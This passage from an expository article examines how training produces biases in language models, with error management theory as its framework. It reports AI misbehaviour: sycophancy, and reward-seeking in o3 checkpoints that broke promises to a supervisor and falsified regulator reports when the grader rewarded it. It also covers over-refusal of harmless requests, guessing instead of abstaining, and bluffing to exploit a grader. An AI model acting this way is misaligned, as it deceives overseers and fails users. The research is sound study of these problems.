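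Shapira and colleagues measured how common such gaps are, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for 30–40% of prompts.

The researchers also tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They had an instruction-tuned model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the rest. Since the language model and the reward model were the same for both groups of prompts, this is good evidence that whether the reward favours agreement determines whether sycophancy rises or falls.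 A version of the model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the instruction-tuned version.

These experiments start from finished reward models, so they don't show that raters caused the gaps. A reward model could favour agreement because it fails to recognize the right answer. The evidence about raters comes from Sharma and colleagues (2024), cited by Shapira and colleagues, who analysed preference data and found that answers matching the user's views were more likely to win a comparison, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) extends this reasoning to changes in the rater's own state, which could affect the reward model similarly.

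Shapira and colleagues suggest that if the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, that person may share the mistake in the prompt and reward the model for repeating it. This could explain the raters' preference, and it would be easy to test by having someone else rate the answers. Sycophancy should then fall, though by less if raters simply like supportive answers.

They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is a penalty on answers that endorse a false belief. In the example with a 60% preference, the penalty is 0.41, equal to the gap, and agreement stays at 30%. The penalty removes RLHF's contribution, but not any agreement the model had already learned from text or instruction data.

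### Siding with the grader

Training on checkable tasks removes raters' tastes from the score, but a model may still learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, looked for this in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking counts as a bias if the model's behaviour is judged against what the user or developer wants.

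The grader usually rewards what the developer wants, so a model behaves the same way whichever one it serves. To separate the two, the researchers changed the model's beliefs. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the copies write code differently, the difference shows whose preference they follow.

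Stating the conflicting preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models can recognize such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5 did so and wrote code in the users' style. Describing only the grader's preference also failed in early trials, because models inferred that other people shared it.

The measure is a difference in log-odds:

Δ = ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)].

R₁ is how often the model uses a style when it believes the grader prefers that style and the other party does not. R₂ is how often it uses the same style when it believes the reverse. A positive Δ means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's.

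Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B that they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party correctly. The exception was a version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four tests, possibly because the original model already favoured the grader.

They then examined four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to make o3 more capable and included no safety training. The documents described pairwise conflicts between the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law over three matters of coding style. On average over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader more often over each of the other three. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. If later checkpoints had only become better at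 learning from the documents, their choices should have changed more in those conflicts too.

The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and weaker or uncertain on the others. The study also covers only one training run, and its checkpoints are not the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

The same method worked when more was at stake than coding style. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish the task. The documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

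| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The grader influenced the late checkpoint more than the early one. The late checkpoint was not simply less honest, since it kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, about falsifying reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

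Training a model to cheat on tests can have the same effect. On one style of code, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120B and 86 in a version trained to exploit its tests. In Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the shift was 2 points before such training and 15 after. Both versions of each model share the same pretraining, so the difference must come from the later training. By the definitions used here, this increase is emergent, even if the model first learned what a grader is from human text.

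### Why bias patterns can still follow the base model

In the cross-tuning experiment, Itzhak and colleagues found that bias patterns followed the base model more than the instruction data. This doesn't necessarily contradict *Instructed to Bias*, where most biases were weak until tuning, because cross-tuning compares tuned models with one another, not with their base models. The experiment therefore can't detect a bias that both instruction datasets produce equally. If both datasets had raised the certainty effect by 0.3 in every model, the distances between models and the silhouette scores would have stayed the same.

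The two results are therefore compatible, but they leave open why scores rise after tuning. Tuning may express a latent tendency that was already in the base model. Alternatively, the studies may have measured different biases, some of which tuning creates. These explanations make different predictions:

| Experiment | If tuning expresses a latent bias | If tuning creates the bias |
|---|---|---|
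| Show a base model the answer format | The bias appears | The bias stays near zero |
| Tune one base model on several unrelated datasets | The bias appears each time | The bias appears only with data or rewards that favour it |
| Keep training after the model answers reliably | The bias levels off | The bias can keep growing |

The certainty effect in Mistral fits the latent account, because a few examples were enough to bring it out. GPT-3 and T5 fit it less well, although a few examples may not be enough for every base model. The account is also plausible for human biases that appear throughout written text. One candidate is the Knobe effect, in which people judge a harmful side effect as more intentional than a helpful one. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found it in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, particularly after tuning.

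The yes–no bias fits the latent account poorly. People lack it, and Centaur did not show it despite being tuned from the same base model as the chat version. Omission bias is harder to classify. People show it in some dilemmas, so a latent version could exist. But tuning on data from human experiments should then have been a good way to bring it out, and Centaur showed no strong omission bias. Loss aversion varied with the instruction data in the cross-tuning experiment, so even biases from the standard batteries may not all have the same origin.

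The latent account explains reward-seeking least well. Even the early o3 checkpoint could complete coding tasks, so learning to answer questions can't explain the later increase in reward-seeking. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened an existing tendency, since the early checkpoint responded slightly to the grader's preferences, but the reward would still explain most of the bias's final size.

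Sycophancy can depend on both tuning and the base model. In the example above, the same raters and the same strong optimization raised agreement from 30% to 76% in one model and from 2% to 13% in the other. Neither model would have become more sycophantic without the raters' preference. A researcher who compared only the tuned models might miss this and conclude from the large difference between them that pretraining caused the bias.

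This possibility limits what cross-tuning can show about where a bias comes from. A bias that varies with the base model could be inherited or could come from ratings that affect some base models more than others. Itzhak and colleagues varied only instruction data, so their result does not extend to ratings or rewards. Testing these would require tuning each base model separately on ratings from two groups that differ in how much they like agreement, and measuring sycophancy before and after tuning.

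## What is error management theory, and what does it predict?

Tracing a bias to text, ratings or reward does not explain why it leans one way. Error management theory (EMT) offers a reason for the direction of some human biases. According to the theory, when people must judge under uncertainty, natural selection favours a lean towards the less harmful mistake. Haselton and Buss (2000) set out the theory in *Error Management Theory* to explain how men and women misread each other's intentions, but the arithmetic behind it is older and applies to any choice between two errors.

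### The decision threshold

A hiker sees a long, thin shape in the grass that could be a snake or a stick. Jumping back from a stick is a false alarm, which wastes a little effort. Standing still beside a snake is a miss, which could be fatal. Let p be the probability of a snake, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Jumping back has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and standing still has an expected cost of pM, so jumping back is cheaper when

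p > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 100, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%. Suppose the hiker meets 10,000 such shapes, each with a 2% chance of being a snake. Jumping every time produces about 9,800 false alarms, at a total cost of 9,800. Never jumping produces only about 200 misses, but they cost 20,000.

| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act when the probability is above |
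|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.99% |
| 30 | 5 | 86% |

*The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) shows that modest differences in harm between the two errors produce most of the drop in the threshold for acting. Making a miss four times as harmful as a false alarm lowers the threshold by 30 percentage points, while going from nine times to 100 times lowers it by only nine. The paper also allows for noisy choices. In one example, where a miss is ten times as harmful, someone who must act at least 90% of the time needs a probability of about 16%, compared with 9% for someone who always takes the better option.

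Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, express the rule in terms of evidence. In their example, there are nine sticks for every snake, and missing a snake is up to 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. At 50 times, an animal should flee if the probability of a snake is above 1/51, or odds of 1 to 50. The odds before it looks closely are 1 to 9, so it should flee unless the evidence reduces them to less than 9/50 (0.18) of that value. This means fleeing even when the shape's appearance is up to about 5.6 times as typical of sticks as of snakes.

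The last row of the table comes from another of their examples, in which the bias runs in the opposite direction. A woman is judging whether a man would stay to help raise a child, and 60% of men would. She loses 30 if she trusts a man who deserts her, and 5 if she doubts a man who would have stayed. She should doubt him until the evidence raises the probability that he would stay from 60% to 86%.

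### The smoke detector principle

In *The smoke detector principle*, the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse (2018) makes the same argument about the body's defences. He observes that coughing, vomiting and anxiety do little harm compared with the disasters they can prevent, so a well-designed body will often set them off needlessly. For the same reason, people accept a smoke alarm that goes off when they burn toast.

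Nesse's rule in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) is that a defence is worthwhile if it does less harm than it can be expected to prevent. Suppose vomiting does 1 unit of harm, and a poison does 100 units if it stays in the stomach but 20 if the person vomits. Vomiting is then worthwhile if the probability of poison is above 1/80, or 1.25%. The threshold formula gives the same answer, because a miss does 79 more units of harm than vomiting would have, the 80 that vomiting prevents minus the 1 it causes. At that threshold, 79 of every 80 responses are false alarms. Nesse recalls in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that this kind of result was at first hard to believe.

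Error management theory predicts that a bias will produce fewer mistakes as the evidence gets clearer, even if the harm from each kind of error stays the same. Suppose the snakes and sticks in Haselton and Nettle's example each give off a signal whose strength follows a bell curve, with the same spread for both. If the two averages are one standard deviation apart, the least harmful policy overall means fleeing from 89% of the sticks and missing 1.3% of the snakes. If they are four standard deviations apart, it means fleeing from only 6% of the sticks and missing 0.8% of the snakes. In both cases, the threshold for fleeing is a 1/51 probability that the object is a snake.

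Many people have arrived at this logic separately. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) lists 17 works that use it, starting with Pascal's argument that it is safer to believe in God because wrongly disbelieving would be so much worse than wrongly believing. Signal detection theory gave the general formula in the 1960s, and engineers and doctors use it to set alarms and read scans. EMT adds the historical claim that the consequences of errors for human ancestors shaped how people judge today.

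### Biased belief or biased action

The derivation holds even if the hiker is right about snakes, because someone who correctly puts the chance of one at 2% should still jump back. This is McKay and Efferson's main objection. Their example is the actor George Clooney. Suppose that missing a romantic opportunity is so much worse for him than a slap in the face that he will approach any woman who has at least a 1% chance of being interested. If he knows that 2% of women are interested, he will approach every woman he meets and be wrong 98% of the time, so his actions are biased towards the less harmful error even though his beliefs are accurate.

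Expected utility theory already predicts such behaviour. If EMT is only the claim that people avoid the more harmful mistake, it adds little to the older theory. McKay and Efferson trace the confusion to *The Paranoid Optimist*, which defines adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true." By that definition, the hiker who jumps back at a 2% chance of a snake believes there is one.

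They also question Haselton and Nettle's standard for an unbiased judgment, which is to accept a belief whenever the evidence is more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. That standard works only when both possibilities are equally common to begin with. If there are nine sticks for every snake and both mistakes are equally harmful, a shape has to be more than nine times as typical of snakes as of sticks before a snake becomes the better guess. Requiring that much evidence correctly accounts for how rare snakes are, but Haselton and Nettle would call it a bias against detecting snakes.

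A biased belief can lead to the same behaviour as a cautious choice. An animal that cannot weigh costs might flee only from things it considers more likely than not to be dangerous. If it overestimates the odds of danger by a factor of 100, it will treat true odds of 1 to 100 as even, and so flee whenever the true probability of danger exceeds 1/101, or just under 1%. An observer who saw only when it fled could not tell it from an animal with accurate beliefs that used 1/101 as its threshold.

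The two animals would differ in other decisions, because an accurate belief is useful for any choice, while the exaggerated one suits only choices in which a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. An animal that exaggerated the odds and also weighed how bad each error is would allow for the difference twice, and would flee from a danger with a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

*On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* (Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues, 2013) similarly distinguishes cognitive biases, which can be optimal, from outcome biases, which are not. It argues that recent evolutionary accounts of overconfidence and self-deception have crucial shortcomings, and that a better theory may require studying how the mechanisms behind behaviour limit what evolution can produce.

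### Why a biased belief might still evolve

McKay and Efferson think EMT does add something new, but that it needs an extra assumption. People judge that an approaching sound will arrive sooner than it really does, which Haselton and Nettle explain by the danger of being ready too late. The best solution would be to estimate the arrival time accurately and start preparing early. But if some constraint prevents the brain from making accurate estimates, the best belief available is a biased one, because it is better to estimate too early than too late.

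Johnson and colleagues, who include Haselton, reply with a list of possible constraints. People rarely know how likely each outcome is or how much harm each error would do, and calculating with these quantities would be slow and prone to error. A biased belief may also take less energy to produce, allow a faster response or be easier to evolve from existing brain circuits. Evolution proceeds by small improvements, so it can get stuck on a biased design if every path to a more accurate one passes through worse designs.

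These are reasons why a biased belief could have evolved, but they don't show that any particular belief did. Showing that would take evidence of a constraint on that judgment, and of what would have been given up for accuracy. Johnson and colleagues point out that people are poor at updating their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but this doesn't explain why their errors should lean in the less harmful direction. McKay and Efferson also see a tension with the common view among evolutionary psychologists that the mind consists of many specialized systems. If these work independently, making one more accurate need not make another worse, so the constraint would have to be something else, such as the amount of brain tissue needed for accurate inference.

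### How an experiment can separate them

One way to isolate belief is to make both errors equally bad. McKay and Efferson discuss an experiment by Wilke and Barrett (2009) in which people did a computer task that involved searching for resources such as fruit. Before each step, they guessed whether the next result would be a hit or a miss, and every correct guess earned the same amount. The results were as random as coin tosses, yet people guessed as if hits and misses came in streaks.

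The guesses aren't convincing evidence of a biased belief, even though neither error was worse than the other. No way of guessing coin tosses is better than any other, so someone who knew the results were random could also have guessed in streaks without losing anything. McKay and Efferson suggest telling people in advance that there will be exactly 50 hits and 50 misses. After two hits, only 48 of the remaining 98 results are hits, so someone with accurate beliefs should guess a miss. People who still guessed that the streak would continue would earn less, and their guesses would be convincing evidence of a biased belief.

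### Men's estimates of women's sexual interest

The theory's best-known application is to courtship. Haselton and Buss argue that an ancestral man who wrongly thought a woman was interested in sex lost some time and effort, while one who missed real interest lost a chance to reproduce. The theory therefore predicts that men overestimate women's interest. For women, they argue, the worse mistake was to trust a man who would leave, so women should tend to underestimate men's commitment. The bias in men was already known, but the bias in women was a new prediction.

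In their second study, 121 male and 168 female undergraduates imagined someone they had dated casually but not slept with. They rated how likely each of 15 behaviours, such as holding hands, was to indicate that person's interest in sex, from −3 (extremely unlikely) to 3 (extremely likely). Men's ratings of women averaged 1.02, while women who rated what the same behaviours would indicate about their own interest averaged 0.13.

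Women might understate their own interest to protect their reputations, so a second questionnaire also asked them about other women's interest. Haselton and Buss expected women to overstate it, because people tend to disparage rivals, and assumed that the truth lay between the two ratings. An estimate by the other sex would then count as an error only if it fell outside that range.

| What people rated | Other sex's estimate | Same sex's estimate | Self-rating |
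|---|---|---|---|
| Women's sexual interest | 0.12 | −0.34 | −1.69 |
| Men's sexual interest | 1.01 | 1.29 | 0.54 |
| Men's commitment | −1.27 | −0.99 | 0.55 |
| Women's commitment | 1.29 | 1.17 | 2.04 |

Only the two predicted errors fell outside the range. Men overestimated women's sexual interest, and women underestimated men's commitment. The size of each error is much less certain. Men overestimated women's interest by 1.81 points if women's self-ratings are right, but by only 0.46 if women's ratings of other women are right. The results of the first questionnaire also fit the theory less well, because women overestimated men's sexual interest too, by 0.32 points.

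These ratings bear on the main objection to EMT because they measure beliefs that nobody had to act on. McKay and Efferson accept that such studies go beyond biased action. They add that men and women may have had different experiences, so they could reasonably start with different expectations and draw different conclusions from the same behaviour. If so, their estimates should converge as they see more of the same evidence. A difference in belief also doesn't imply poor judgment overall. According to Haselton and Nettle, men's and women's ratings of how much interest each behaviour showed correlated above 0.90, so men knew which signals were stronger even though they read too much into them.

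Haselton and Buss acknowledge that imagined dates are a weak substitute for real ones. Earlier studies of live conversations had also found that men perceived more sexual interest in women than women did, but the evidence for women's scepticism about commitment came only from questionnaires.

The theory also predicted that men would not overestimate the interest of their own sisters, and the 59 men with eligible sisters did rate them lower than other women, at −1.03 compared with 0.02. But women rated their brothers lower than other men by an even larger margin, at −0.50 compared with 1.37, which the theory had not predicted. A general reluctance to think of siblings as sexual would explain both results. Haselton and Buss suggested that a better test would be whether men also stop overestimating the interest of women past childbearing age.

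Another explanation is projection, in which people assume that others share their feelings. Haselton and Buss reject it because men rated themselves, other men and women differently. Those ratings rule out men simply assigning their own level of interest to women, but a man's interest could still raise his estimate of a woman's. A later thesis, *Misperception of Romantic and Sexual Interests*, found that people's own interest strongly predicted how much they misperceived the other person's. It also found the expected errors about romantic interest in only some of the pairs it studied.

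### Which biases the theory covers

Haselton and Nettle apply EMT to three groups of human biases. The first protects against physical harm and includes the fear of snakes and spiders, lasting aversions to foods eaten before an illness, and avoidance of people who look sick. The second concerns other people's intentions, such as the tendency of newcomers to a group to suspect that others dislike them. The third is optimism about oneself. When failed attempts do little harm and success brings large benefits, people do better if they overestimate their chances. EMT therefore predicts that people will be fearful about external dangers but hopeful about their own efforts, which is why Haselton and Nettle call them paranoid optimists. One piece of supporting evidence is that people think they are less likely than average to have a car accident when they are driving, but not when they are passengers.

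Overconfidence fits this pattern when it means overestimating the chance of winning something. In a model by Johnson and Fowler (2011), which Johnson and colleagues summarize, overconfidence evolves if rivals are hard to assess and the prize is large enough compared with the harm from a fight. In one version, the prize must be worth more than 1.5 times that harm, and in another, more than 0.7 times. The argument doesn't extend to being too sure of a historical date, because neither error is reliably less harmful.

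EMT is meant to explain only some biases. Haselton, Bryant and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive rationality*, attribute others to mental shortcuts that usually work, or to tests that pose unnatural problems or apply the wrong standard. They count hindsight bias, in which people remember their predictions as more accurate than they were, as a shortcut bias and explain it as a side effect of updating memory. They attribute some cases of confirmation bias to the test.

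Anchoring fits the theory poorly because estimates shift toward the anchor, whether it is high or low. If one error is consistently worse than the other, estimates should shift in the same direction each time. The theory also explains little about the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because neither answer is a false alarm or a miss about anything that could harm or benefit the person judging.

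Johnson and colleagues claim more broadly that EMT can account for most if not all psychological biases. They argue that the two possible errors are almost never equally harmful, so some bias should nearly always be beneficial. But if any difference in harm can explain a bias, it is easy to find one that fits after the fact. Haselton and Nettle come close to doing this when they discuss people who underestimate their risk of illness. They admit that this seems to contradict the theory, since missing a health threat is dangerous, but they reinterpret it as optimism about one's own efforts to stay healthy. The comparison between drivers and passengers makes that reading plausible, but reinterpreting results this way would let the theory explain both underestimates and overestimates of risk. Its best support therefore comes from predictions made in advance, such as women's scepticism about commitment.

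Other evolutionary accounts of bias don't assume that one kind of error is more harmful than another. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) argue in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* that decision rules suited to the complexity of the natural world can look irrational in the simplified settings of most experiments.

### The conditions for an error management bias

The theory applies only under uncertainty, because someone who could always tell snakes from sticks would not need to risk one error to avoid the other. One error must also be more harmful than the other, consistently enough for a fixed bias to help. If the worse error varies by situation, the bias should vary too, provided there is a reliable cue to which error is worse. Haselton and Nettle cite experiments in which darkness strengthened stereotypes of other ethnic groups as violent but had little effect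 on stereotypes of them as lazy or ignorant.

Finally, the consequences of errors must affect which designs survive. Rats and people learn to avoid a food after a single illness, but vampire bats, which drink fresh blood from living animals and so have little risk of eating spoiled food, lack this ability. Consequences that have not influenced selection should not produce a bias, however serious they are today. In experiments described by Haselton and Nettle, people overestimated how often electric shocks followed pictures of snakes or spiders, but not how often they followed pictures of damaged electrical outlets, although outlets are more likely to cause shocks. Applying the theory to a language model therefore requires knowing which errors its training penalized, because harm to users that never affected the loss or the reward could not have shaped the model.

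## Do the error costs in training produce the biases the theory expects?

For a language model, training takes the place of natural selection, and loss or reward takes the place of fitness. The penalty for an error is easier to measure in training than in evolution, because a developer can look up how many points a wrong answer loses. Nobody knows how many fewer children an ancestral man had because he missed a sign of sexual interest.

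### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

The match is closest in reinforcement learning. With GRPO, a common algorithm, the model writes several answers to the same question. The answers vary, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average, so the kinds that score well become more common.

Text prediction fits the theory less well. Evolution acts on what an animal does, so a false belief does no harm unless it leads to a harmful action. The prediction loss scores the model's probabilities directly, so a model gains nothing by overstating how often snakes come up in the text, however deadly they are. A base model may still inherit biases from people whose ancestors were harmed more by some errors than by others. The theory therefore predicts that a model will develop error management biases of its own mainly where training scores its answers.

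Even in reinforcement learning, the pretrained model limits what rewards can change. Developers usually penalize a model for moving far from its pretrained version, so *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes this stage as redistributing probability within what the model had already learned. A behaviour that never appears in the model's samples can't be rewarded. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), rewarding models for saying "I don't know" changed their behaviour on multiple-choice medical questions. The approach failed on open-ended questions because the original model gave that answer too rarely for training to reinforce it.

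### Guessing when unsure

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that models guess like this because tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a random date, with a 1 in 365 chance, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

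In the terms of error management theory, answering is the action, a wrong answer is a false alarm, and withholding a right answer is a miss. The false alarm costs nothing compared with abstaining and the miss costs one point, so the decision threshold is zero. To raise the threshold to t, Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score for answering is then

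p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

| Points lost for an error | Answer only if confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Benchmarks are not training rewards, but developers want their models to do well on them. The usual reward for checkable tasks has the same flaw, since it gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know".

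Grading can't explain every false answer, because base models produce falsehoods before anyone grades them. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Birthdays can't be worked out from patterns in the text, and a well-calibrated model that hasn't learned a birthday must spread its probability over many dates. Error costs help explain why further training doesn't teach the model to answer "I don't know".

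That part of the argument rests on arithmetic and a review of benchmarks, and testing it requires changing the grading. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) did this in *Honesty over Accuracy* by training copies of one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with different penalties for errors on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5 points, errors fell below 2%, and the model learned to abstain much more often on hard puzzles (60–95%) than on easy ones (5–10%).

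On competition mathematics problems, a 10-point penalty for errors reduced a larger model's error rate from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from almost zero to 34%. The share of right answers fell from about 89% to 63%. Whether this is an improvement depends on the penalty for an error. If a right answer earns one point and an error loses 10, the cautious model scores about 35 points on 100 problems and the original scores about −25. With no penalty for errors, the original scores about 89 and the cautious model 63.

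The theory fits less well at the highest penalty. With a penalty of 20 points, the puzzle model should answer whenever it is more than 95% sure, but it learned to abstain every time and so earned nothing. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 earned 0.56 points per puzzle under the harsher scoring, so a better policy existed. The model probably failed to find it because once every sampled answer is "I don't know", no answer scores above the group's average and training has nothing to reinforce.

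Changing the reward for abstaining also changes how often a model abstains. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*, the small model Granite-3.3-2B never said "I don't know" when that answer scored -0.5 points, and always said it when it scored 0.3. Qwen-3-4B, which knew more of the answers, abstained on 41% of the questions at 0.3 points. These experiments are better evidence than a comparison of released models, because only the rewards and penalties differ between copies of the same model.

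### Refusing harmless requests

Chat models can also be too cautious. For example, a model may refuse to answer a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods in order to watch for them. Error management theory can accommodate both guessing and over-refusal if training penalizes failing to answer more heavily in the first case and answering more heavily in the second. For refusals, a false alarm is a needless refusal, and a miss is helping someone do harm. If training penalizes a miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm, the model should refuse any request with more than a 10% chance of being harmful.

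*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of caution in 32 models. One model wrote harmful requests and rewrote them as harmless ones that looked similar, and the benchmark kept those that a panel of three other models judged safe. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of about 1,000 especially difficult harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two rates. On the full set of 80,000 harmless requests, an early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49% and Claude 2.1 refused 73%. These figures are historical, since all 32 models date from 2024 or earlier and the newer ones already refused less than their predecessors.

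The correlation suggests that the models differed mainly in their thresholds. If they had differed mainly in their ability to recognize harm, the better ones would have refused more of the harmful requests and fewer of the harmless ones, and the correlation would have been negative. But a threshold can be low for reasons unrelated to error costs, for example because many of the sample answers used for tuning were refusals. Cui and colleagues did not measure the error costs in any of these models' training, so their result is compatible with the theory but does not test it.

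Where the refusals occur also does little to test the theory. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) selected harmless prompts close to a model's internal boundary between safe and unsafe, and these drew far more refusals than an ordinary sample. Error management theory predicts more mistakes in ambiguous cases, but so does any account in which a model applies a threshold to noisy evidence.

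A closer test comes from training models to recognize unanswerable questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) varied the penalty for abstaining on a question that did have an answer. With no penalty, the model was best at declining unanswerable questions, but it also declined many answerable ones, and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. A penalty of half a point reduced these needless refusals, and a penalty of one point reduced them further. The theory predicts this pattern when false alarms are penalized more heavily. However, the experiment concerned missing information, and safety training may work differently. An equivalent test for safety training would vary the penalty for refusing harmless requests while holding the penalty for harmful answers fixed. The same design could test whether such penalties also produce omission bias.

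### Telling a model what an error costs

A person who learns that wrong answers lose marks will usually guess less. If models did the same, developers could set the threshold for answering in the prompt, without retraining.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer earned one point, abstaining earned zero and an error lost between 0.1 and 100 points. The models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty. On the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% when penalties were 10 points or more. At those penalties it should have answered only when it was at least 91% sure, rising to 99% at the highest penalty. Its decisions matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time. When the researchers instead used its stated confidence and these thresholds to decide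 which questions it answered, its loss per question, adjusted for the size of the penalty, fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

Mohamadi and colleagues found the same insensitivity in 11 models with penalties from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time. Error management theory, read strictly, predicts this result. A penalty that appears only in a prompt never affected the training reward, so it could not have shaped the model. The models kept a policy suited to unpenalized errors, much as people remain more afraid of snakes than of electrical outlets.

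Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train a flexible threshold by stating a randomly chosen penalty in each training prompt and applying it in the reward. The resulting model abstained only slightly more as the stated penalty rose, and it did not match separate models trained for each penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a fixed penalty trains a model for one level of risk, so a new error cost generally requires retraining or a different model.

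Other models did respond to instructions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o multiple-choice questions and told it to answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated threshold. It abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When the threshold was 46%, it still abstained half the time at 80% confidence.

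The prompts may explain much of this disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold, while the other two studies stated a penalty and left the model to work out the threshold from it. Abstaining was also more attractive in Kumaran's study, where it meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. Small changes in wording mattered too. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80%, so the researchers wrote 20 paraphrases and chose one that it followed. Giving the same model the same questions with either "errors lose nine points" or "answer only above 90%" would show whether working out the threshold is the obstacle.

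Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, asked 15 models whether clinical notes contained a mistake. A neutral prompt asked for an ordinary review, and a conservative one told the model to prefer "no error" if the note was ambiguous. On at least one of the four datasets, seven models went from flagging too many notes under the neutral prompt to flagging too few under the conservative one. This is not clear further evidence that prompts can move the threshold, because the conservative prompt never mentioned the cost of either mistake. It named the preferred answer, so a model could comply without weighing one mistake against the other.

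The shift did not make the models better at spotting mistakes. Each faulty note had a correct version that differed by one sentence, and a model that guessed at random would classify both versions correctly 25% of the time. Thirteen of the 15 models did worse than that on average. Signal detection theory predicts no improvement from such a shift, since moving a threshold only trades one kind of error for the other.

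Language also affected the threshold. In one benchmark, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 78% of the English notes and 41% of the Chinese notes, although half of each set contained mistakes. Missing a medical error does the same harm in either language, so differences in training data or in the model's command of Chinese are more plausible causes than a difference in error costs.

### A threshold calculated before training

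It is easy to find a cost that fits a bias already observed. When Kumaran and colleagues let GPT-4o abstain and advised it to be cautious, without naming a threshold, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%. Under the formula of Kalai and colleagues, that threshold corresponds to a penalty of 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3 points per error. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that differences between models reflect implicit differences in the cost of errors, but leave open whether training produced those differences. Because every threshold corresponds to some penalty, a cost inferred from a model's behaviour cannot be tested against that same behaviour.

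Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, avoided this problem by calculating the threshold before training began. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a short computer program is correct or buggy. A test can confirm a bug but can't prove that there is none, so the reward pays b points for "correct" without checking. It pays r points for "buggy", but only if the model supplies an input on which the program fails. If the model finds such an input in a fraction p of its attempts, reporting a bug in a faulty program earns pr points on average. Calling the program correct is a bluff that always earns b. Honest reports should therefore survive training if

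pr/b > 1.

One of the coding models succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts before training, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b.

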